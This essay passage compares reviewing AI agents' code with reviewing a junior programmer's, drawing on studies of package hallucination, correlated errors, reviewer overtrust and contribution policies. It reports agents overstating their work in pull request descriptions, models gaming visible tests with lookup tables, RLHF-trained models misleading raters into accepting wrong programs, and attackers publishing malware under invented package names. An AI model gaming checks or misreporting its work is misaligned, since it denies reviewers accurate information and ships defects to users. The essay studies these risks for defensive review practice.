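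A junior who tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error message and looks up the right name. An agent can do the same, though the models in Churilov's study could not. But an attacker can prompt a model many times, collect the package names it invents, and publish malicious packages under those names, so that the installation succeeds. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study (25 of 2,282) had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. A reviewer should therefore check that a package is the one the task needs, as well as that it exists.

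The attack works because models repeat the package names they invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. A reviewer who finds an invented package in one patch has good reason to search for the same name in others. But the reviewer can't predict from it what other names the model will invent, whereas a teacher can infer from one misuse of `==` how a student writes all text comparisons.

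### Changes of wording and repeated runs

A model's errors can depend on details of the request that seem irrelevant, whereas a junior's misconception usually persists however the task is worded. One of the ten patterns Tambon and colleagues found was "prompt-biased code", which follows particular words or examples in the request too closely. In Churilov's study, the models invented about 5% of package names when answering questions written by another model, and between 2% and 3% for questions people had posted online. The two sets of questions may also have covered different topics, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

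How often models fail also depends on the programming language. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to solve three old contest problems in four languages. On one problem, 15.5% of the programs in C, C++ and Java failed completely, compared with 65.7% of those in Pascal. The researchers suggest that the models had seen little Pascal in training.

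General instructions about how to work made much less difference. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 problems with three styles of prompt: a plain request for a program, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Across the three styles, the share of fully correct programs ranged only from 37.8% to 42.8%, and the style had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

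A model can produce different code each time it is given the same prompt, because it chooses its tokens partly at random. When Almeida and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.5 to 1.5 on one problem, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964. Any two programs written at the higher setting were also less likely to fail on the same inputs, so the extra randomness made errors more varied as well as more common.

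The variation has limits. In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks and failed every time on others. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that programs written by the same model tended to fail the same tests, especially on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the task allows.

A junior who rewrites a function brings the same beliefs to the second version. An agent's second version may drop the original error and introduce another, so a reviewer who asks for a rewrite has to review the whole function again. The variation can also help the reviewer find errors. If three runs of the same request produce programs that give three different totals for November, at least two of the totals are wrong. Even if all three totals match, the programs may share a mistake.

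### Hard cases for people and models

In one of Almeida and colleagues' problems, a process repeatedly halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, the program has to find the longest sequence this process produces from any starting number between them. The researchers ran human and AI programs on 5,000 pairs of numbers. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 pairs, exactly the number of pairs in which the first number is larger than the second. The programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first.

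The open models often failed on the same 3,725 pairs, while the commercial models' programs failed on them only about 2.5% of the time. People and the weaker models apparently overlooked the same edge case. On another problem, the commercial models did badly on nearly every input and people did fairly well, perhaps because the models formatted their output incorrectly.

People's errors can overlap considerably. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students didn't communicate with each other, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Most of the shared failures were later traced to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry.

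Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 programs that passed the same preliminary test of 200 cases, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the agents' faults were also in geometry. Two of the launch rules depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), for example, fit inside a circle of radius 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 3.

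This mistake behaves like a misconception. It gives wrong answers whenever the three points lie nearly in a line, it affected both rules, and a reviewer who understood it would know where else to look. So not all model errors are independent like the 2% in the loop example. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found something similar when they examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. These programs used totals, such as the grid's size, to decide whether the values on the grid were connected, without checking where the values were. A reviewer who saw only the failed tests might have thought there were many separate defects.

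So the comparison with a junior holds for misread requirements and missed edge cases. It is worth asking what happens when the first number is larger, or when the list is empty, whoever wrote the code. But all these studies compare several attempts at the same task, so they don't show whether an agent that uses the wrong circle in the missile program will also use it in a program for planning delivery routes, as a reviewer would expect a junior to do.

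### Shared mistakes and review by a second model

A junior's misconception affects one person's code, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so its mistakes can recur wherever people give it similar tasks. Two teams that use the same model may get the same bug, so neither can treat the other's program as independent confirmation of its own.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, probably in part because they learn from much of the same text. Churilov suggests that every model learns the same wrong name for a package from tutorials that call it by an informal name. On average, two models in that study shared about 22% of the package names that either one invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005, or 34%.

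Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured how this affects the value of a second opinion. They combined several programs for the same problem and took the majority answer on each test. Once they had removed programs that failed a few basic tests, combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement they would have expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure was 24% when all five came from the same model. No combination did better than the best single model.

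Voting helped more in Ron and colleagues' study, where the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

The evidence on whether better models share more mistakes is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were models from the same developer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results may be right, since the first comes from multiple-choice questions and the second from programs.

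A human-written program and an AI-written one can make a more reliable pair than two programs of the same kind. Almeida and colleagues considered pairs that fail only if both programs fail on the same input. On one problem, with programs that each failed about once in 100,000 inputs, a pair of human-written programs failed 212 times less often than a single program. A pair of AI-written programs failed 119 times less often, and a mixed pair failed 407 times less often. If failures were independent, the figure would have been 100,000, so even the mixed pairs shared many mistakes. On this problem, at least, people and models had trouble with somewhat different inputs.

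The same problem can affect a model that reviews another model's code. Suppose that 10 of 100 patches are defective and the reviewing model normally misses one defect in ten, so one defective patch gets through. If four of the ten defects come from mistakes that both models make, and the reviewing model approves all four, between four and five get through. The real effect could be smaller, because a model may notice mistakes in review that it would make when writing code. The studies of shared failures tested models only on writing code, not on reviewing it.

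A reviewing model from a different developer is therefore better than another copy of the model that wrote the code, but its approval still isn't independent evidence. A check that doesn't rely on what models have learned is more useful. If an agent adds an unfamiliar package, five models may all accept the name because each would have invented it too. The registry shows whether the package exists, who published it and when. The documentation of the library the agent meant to use gives the correct package name.

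## What polish, confidence and accountability tell a reviewer

Looking up a package or writing a test takes time, so a reviewer has to decide which patches to check that closely. The appearance of a junior's patch helps with that decision. Tangled code suggests confusion, a hesitant description suggests doubt, and changes spread over thirty files suggest that the junior lost track of the task. The junior's name on the patch also means that somebody will answer for it. Reviewers learned these cues from people, and each may be a better or worse guide when the author is a model.

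### Clean code with a wrong assumption

A junior who is unsure how to sort dates may write forty lines of nested conditions, with a leftover print statement and a variable called `temp2`. Most reviewers slow down when they see that. An agent that makes the same mistake about dates may submit this:

```python
def order_history(orders):
    """Return a customer's orders, newest first."""
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.date, reverse=True)
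```

If `order.date` holds day/month/year text, the function puts orders in the wrong sequence. Its name, description and code are consistent with each other, so the reviewer will find the mistake only by checking how the shop stores its dates, probably in another file.

Suppose that 10 of a junior's 100 patches are defective, and that 5 of those 10 look clumsy, as do 9 of the 90 sound ones. A clumsy patch is then defective 36% of the time (5 of 14) and a clean-looking one about 6% of the time (5 of 86). Now suppose that a model also writes 10 defective patches in 100, but all 100 look clean. A reviewer used to this junior would put the risk of a defect in each of the model's patches at 6%, but it is 10%, because the model's defective patches look as clean as its sound ones.

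AI models are not completely uniform, but Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions resemble each other in structure more than they resemble human code, whichever model wrote them. They advise reviewers to look for missing input checks rather than excessive complexity. A junior programmer's complicated conditions at least show that they thought about unusual cases.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about review, calls this polish "surface plausibility". Practitioners also complained that they have to reconstruct what AI code was meant to do before they can judge it. Clean code makes it easy to skip that step, because a reader can take the intention from the function's name.

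### Spinellis on plausible faults

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that faults in AI code are harder to find because they look right. People slip, get overloaded, misapply a rule or cling to their first idea, and a reviewer who thinks differently may well notice the resulting mistake. But a model builds its code from the most probable next tokens, so the code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

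Spinellis adds that reviewers may not know what they have failed to understand. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the change will not work. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests without understanding it. People also overestimate their own understanding, especially of how things work. Psychologists found that students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Similarly, a reviewer can read a tidy function, feel that it makes sense, and approve it without being able to predict what it does with an unusual input.

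Parts of this argument claim too much. The hurdle also fails for people working without AI, since many students have written working programs that they could not explain. Human faults can look plausible too, as the junior's date sort did to anyone who hadn't thought about the order of day and month. And next-token prediction only partly explains the code a model writes, because later training changes it. These objections don't rule out a more modest claim, that a model's faults often come without the clumsiness that gives a junior's away. Spinellis does not measure how much harder this makes them to find.

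The experiments so far are closely related to this question but don't settle it. A direct test would be to put the same fault into clumsy and polished code and count how many reviewers find it in each.

- *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision carried a human or an AI label had no statistically supported effect.
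- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in more complex code, though their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so the extra time may or may not have helped.
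- Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without AI-written comments, and compared the code they later submitted with those solutions. The comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code the programmers adopted, whatever their expertise.

The last result is relevant to Spinellis's expectation that junior programmers are more at risk of accepting faulty AI code, because experienced programmers were also influenced by comments. But the experiment measured whether programmers adopted commented code, not whether they made errors, and adopting such code is a mistake only if the code is wrong.

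Together, these results suggest that telling reviewers an AI wrote the code does not reliably improve their decisions, and that complexity is itself a danger. A reviewer gains more from asking for a smaller or simpler patch than from being reminded to be careful.

### Training for approval

Training can widen the gap between code that looks right and code that is right. Most tasks have no perfect check for correctness, so developers reward a model when a person approves its code or the code passes tests. Code that only looks correct to the person rating it earns the same reward as code that is correct.

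Suppose a model gets 60% of its programs right, and people approve 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65%. If the wrong programs become tidier, so that people approve 40% of them, the approval rate rises to 73% even though no more programs work. Training that rewards approval therefore favours tidiness as well as correctness, and it favours tidiness most on tasks that are hard to check.

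Jia and colleagues' small model, which learned to pass its visible tests with lookup tables, is an extreme case. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect with human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, did not make the models in this experiment better at programming tasks. But after the training, people with a few minutes to judge each program accepted wrong programs about 18 percentage points more often.

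These models were small or older, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current agents. The pressure comes from the scoring, so better tests and better-informed raters reduce it. Juniors feel some of this pressure too, since they want their patches approved. But a junior who learns to write code that pleases reviewers usually has to deal with that code again when it breaks.

### Overtrust and the word "junior"

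Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. According to Spinellis, it can lead reviewers to accept wrong suggestions, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, and to overlook what the system left out, such as a missing test. Kretz and Steinhagen draw on the same line of research when they warn about misplaced patience with an AI "junior".

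The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In code review, rejecting a patch likewise takes more effort than approving it with one click, because the reviewer has to find a fault and explain it.

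The bias also affects people who write code with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related tasks. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. If they had been submitting patches, their confidence would have misled a reviewer.

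Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for overtrust in 11,429 real reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from about 1.0 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.8 in their latest. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell over the first half of 2025, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

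Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. The agents were updated during the period, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. They found that a person's reviewing experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better code wasn't the whole explanation. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which agent patches are safe to approve quickly. Researchers would have to count the defects in the approved code to tell these explanations apart.

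When asked, reviewers describe themselves as suspicious. Rahman and colleagues gave 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve after reasoning through critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval when part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
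| Pause the review when ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers can be consistent with the rising approval rates. A person may distrust AI code in general and still approve a patch with little scrutiny after reviewing dozens that month, and the two studies covered different people. Questions that invite a comparison may also exaggerate the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with a similar design, warns of this, though substantial groups of its respondents reported treating human and AI pull requests alike.

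An experiment at Microsoft gives better evidence of how labels affect reviews. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code. They randomly labelled the author of each piece as a Level 1 (junior) or Principal engineer, and as having used AI or not. The AI label made no detectable difference, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer. The effect was small, at about 0.15 on a combined scale of standardised ratings.

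This bears on the dispute between Böckeler and her critics over how people respond to the word "junior". The engineers judged the supposed junior more harshly but left no more comments on the junior's code, so there is no sign that their lower opinion led them to inspect it more closely. The authors in the experiment were people, and the number of comments is a rough measure of effort. Still, a team that calls its agent a junior may rate its code lower without reviewing it any better.

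### What a confident answer is worth

A junior might write in a pull request, "I'm not sure this handles refunds." The remark helps the reviewer decide where to look, because a junior's doubt usually has a cause, such as a case they couldn't work out. Juniors also hide doubts, so a junior's confident description doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

A model can express confidence in words or give a percentage. Its percentages are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Among all the programs to which it assigns a probability *p* of being correct, a share *p* should actually be correct:

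P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

Suppose a model is 95% confident in 150 patches, of which 120 are correct, and 70% confident in another 50, of which 30 are correct. It is overconfident in both groups, since its real success rates are 80% and 60%. A common summary, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and success, weighting each group by its size:

(150/200) × |0.95 − 0.80| + (50/200) × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.1375

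Its confidence is therefore off by about 14 percentage points on average, but a reviewer can still use it because it tends to be lower for defective patches. The model expressed the lower confidence in 20 of its 50 defective patches (40%) and 30 of its 150 correct ones (20%), so lower confidence was twice as common among defective patches (a likelihood ratio of 2). A model that is right 75% of the time and states 75% for every patch is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer choose which patches to read because it is the same for good and bad code.

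Measurements on code have been discouraging on both counts, at least for older and smaller models. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), Claudio Spiess and colleagues found that the models they tested were not well calibrated until the researchers used known results to rescale the models' confidence. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues found that stated confidence was also a poor guide for most of the models they tested. Farrag showed that newer models can be much better at judging short functions, but they were not much better at judging the harder implementations that Cuadron and Gupta used.

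None of these experiments measured the tone of pull request descriptions, where a reviewer would notice a junior's hesitation. In these descriptions, agents often overstate what they have done. The tone also depends on instructions. An agent will usually list its uncertainties if the programmer asks for them but may list none if told to be brief, even though the code is the same.

AI models vary widely in how often they guess at factual questions instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the rate of guessing among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and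 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates come from factual questions, not code, and they don't show how often a model is wrong overall. A model that often declines to answer factual questions may still submit a doubtful patch without comment, because an agent's task is to produce a patch and it rarely has the option to decline. A reviewer can infer from the figures that a lack of expressed doubt probably means different things for different models. A team that wants to use its agent's expressions of doubt should record them alongside the defects found later and check whether the two are correlated.

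### Patches too large to read

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that ordinary review worked because senior engineers happened to be able to read code faster than juniors could write it. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and has two hours a day to do so. A junior who submits 150 lines a day takes up a quarter of that time. An agent that submits 3,000 lines would require ten hours of review.

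Jurkowska (2025), in *AI-assisted Coding is Not Doing My Dishes and Laundry*, rejects the advice to review AI code like a junior's. A junior's pull request usually changes a few files for a single task. AI tools produce hundreds of lines in seconds, dozens of times a day, and programmers come to see reviewing it all as normal. Before AI, a very large pull request was bad practice because reviewers would miss things in it. Jurkowska also finds that reading the code is no longer enough, and that a reviewer has to run the program and test it thoroughly in case something got lost among a thousand new lines. Reviewers of AI code also lack the shared habits and trust that a team builds by hiring and working with people.

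The objection is practical. The advice assumes that reviewers have time to read a thousand AI-written lines as carefully as a junior's fifty, but few do. Jurkowska's own remedy is to use AI on one part of a project at a time, so that each change stays small enough to read.

A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, suggests that many teams have this problem (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it.

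- Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown.
- Review had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%.
- Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI code before accepting it, only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human code. Another question found that 58% understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.
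- Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the effects of a change would reach.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up. The answers could still be accurate, and a larger study points the same way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from a large software company. The volume and size of changes added to reviewers' burden, as did authors who did not look after their own changes. The study also found that people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, which doesn't help the case for buying AI review.

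Size and speed mean something different when the author is a model. A junior who returns a week's work after one morning has probably skipped something, and a junior's giant patch may show that they never worked out how to divide the task. An agent is fast on every task, so its speed doesn't suggest that it skipped anything, and its giant patch may only mean that the request was too broad. A giant patch is still dangerous, because it has more places for defects and each line gets less attention. A reviewer can reasonably ask for it to be split without concluding anything about whether the agent understood the task.

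### Who answers for the code

A junior's accountability reassures a reviewer in two ways. The junior had a reason to check the patch before submitting it, because a bad one would waste their time and hurt their reputation. And if the patch fails later, somebody can ask the junior about it and expect them to fix it. An agent loses nothing if its patch fails. It may apologise fluently afterwards, but the prospect of apologising did not make it more careful.

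Teams have not settled who is accountable in the junior's place. In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system accepts it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

Open-source projects, where strangers can submit patches, have mostly put the responsibility on the human submitter. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) classified 281 project policies on AI contributions. Of these policies, 83.3% welcome or permit AI-assisted code, but 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining the code, and 43.4% explicitly hold the human contributor accountable.

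LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, has one of the fullest policies on AI use. Contributors must read all AI-written code and text before asking anyone else to, and should be "able to answer questions about their work during review". They count as the authors and are fully accountable. The project also strongly recommends that they write pull request descriptions themselves, and forbids AI tools on the easy tasks it sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

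The Rust project recently adopted stricter rules on the use of LLMs in its main code base. Five of the project's teams agreed to the rules, which do not apply to Rust's other code (Nelson, 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*). The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* describes models as "not a substitute for thought". Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* reports that contributors must understand the problem, verify the result and take full responsibility. It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* reports that contributors of AI-written code must also arrange the change with a reviewer beforehand and test it fully, and that both contributor and reviewer must understand it.

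Each Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies their right to submit it. AI agents may not add this line, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cite reviewers' limited time and the need for trust between submitters and reviewers.

Many projects in Hora and colleagues' collection make the same demand more briefly. PostHog, for example, tells contributors, "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain". At the other extreme, gemini-voyager doesn't require contributors to fully understand every line their agent wrote.

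STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has adopted a similar test. Authors may still use AI, but each submission to the 2027 meeting must include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it added the requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

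Some programmers apply the rule to their own agents' work. Brasil (2026), in *When I reject AI code even if it works*, rejects AI code whenever he cannot explain the approach in his own words. If Spinellis is right that people easily overestimate their understanding, a programmer who tries to explain the approach may find a gap they would otherwise have missed.

### When the submitter learned the explanation from the model

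These policies bring back the explanation rule, but the submitter now has to explain code that they did not write. The original rule was based on the assumption that authors understood their code when they wrote it. A submitter may have come to understand the model's code afterwards, by reading it, testing it, or asking the model what it does.

A submitter's bad explanation can still be a warning. Whether the submitter understands the agent's draft has no effect on how good the draft was, but someone who studies it may find a defect and have it fixed. Suppose that 20% of an agent's drafts are defective. If 100 submitters study their drafts and have half of the defective ones fixed, they submit 10 defective patches. Another 100 who submit their drafts unread submit 20. If everyone who studied their draft can explain it and nobody else can, 10% of the patches with good explanations are defective,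 compared with 20% of those with bad ones.

Now suppose that half of those who didn't study the code learn the model's account of it, and that their patches are as likely to be defective as those of the others who didn't study it. Good explanations now accompany 150 patches, of which 20 (13%) are defective. Bad explanations accompany the other 50, of which 10 (20%) are defective, the same rate as before. If everyone learned the model's account, all 200 explanations would sound good and 15% of the patches would be defective, which is the overall rate. A good explanation is therefore less reassuring when some people are repeating the model's account. A bad one is as much of a warning as before, but reviewers hear it less often.

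It is fine for a submitter to learn how code works from the model, just as a junior may learn it from a colleague and understand it well afterwards. The danger is that the submitter will pass on the model's mistakes. A submitter who learned from the model that sorting the date column puts the newest orders first, for example, will sincerely repeat the error. The submitter's explanation then seems to confirm the model's, even though the submitter never worked out the answer independently.

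Some projects have tried to keep AI out of discussions with contributors. The policy of Nix, a tool for installing software, includes the line "Human communication must remain human", and 27.8% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied forbid AI in comments and discussions. LLVM objects to contributors passing maintainers' feedback to a model, because nobody learns anything from it. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, which covers a shared collection of tests for web browsers, requires contributors to label any AI-written passages and keep them out of the main text of descriptions and replies. But a submitter can still reword a model's answer, and the Rust Project acknowledges that it cannot enforce many of its policy's clauses.

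A STOC video is harder to fake than a written reply because an author has to spend time preparing it and appear under their own name. But viewers can't ask the author questions during a recording. An author could rehearse the model's explanation until it sounded natural, and viewers might not be able to tell.

Live questions work better when they go beyond what the model is likely to have covered. A reviewer could ask the submitter of the `page_count` function to predict the result for 20 orders before anyone runs it, or ask the submitter of the date sort where the dates come from and in what form. Someone who has tried the code can answer, and may have found the defect while trying it, but someone who has only memorised an explanation will often be stuck. The reviewer can also ask which inputs the submitter ran and what happened, and then repeat those runs.

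Even from a failed answer, a reviewer learns more about the submitter than about the patch, as was the case with students. That is useful to a project deciding whom to trust with a larger task or who could maintain the code next year. Requiring submitters to understand every patch also protects reviewers' time, because a person who has to do that can't submit fifty a day. LLVM asks that a contribution be worth more than the effort of reviewing it. One of its examples of a good AI-assisted contribution is a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. A reviewer can check such a proof even if the submitter could have explained little unaided.
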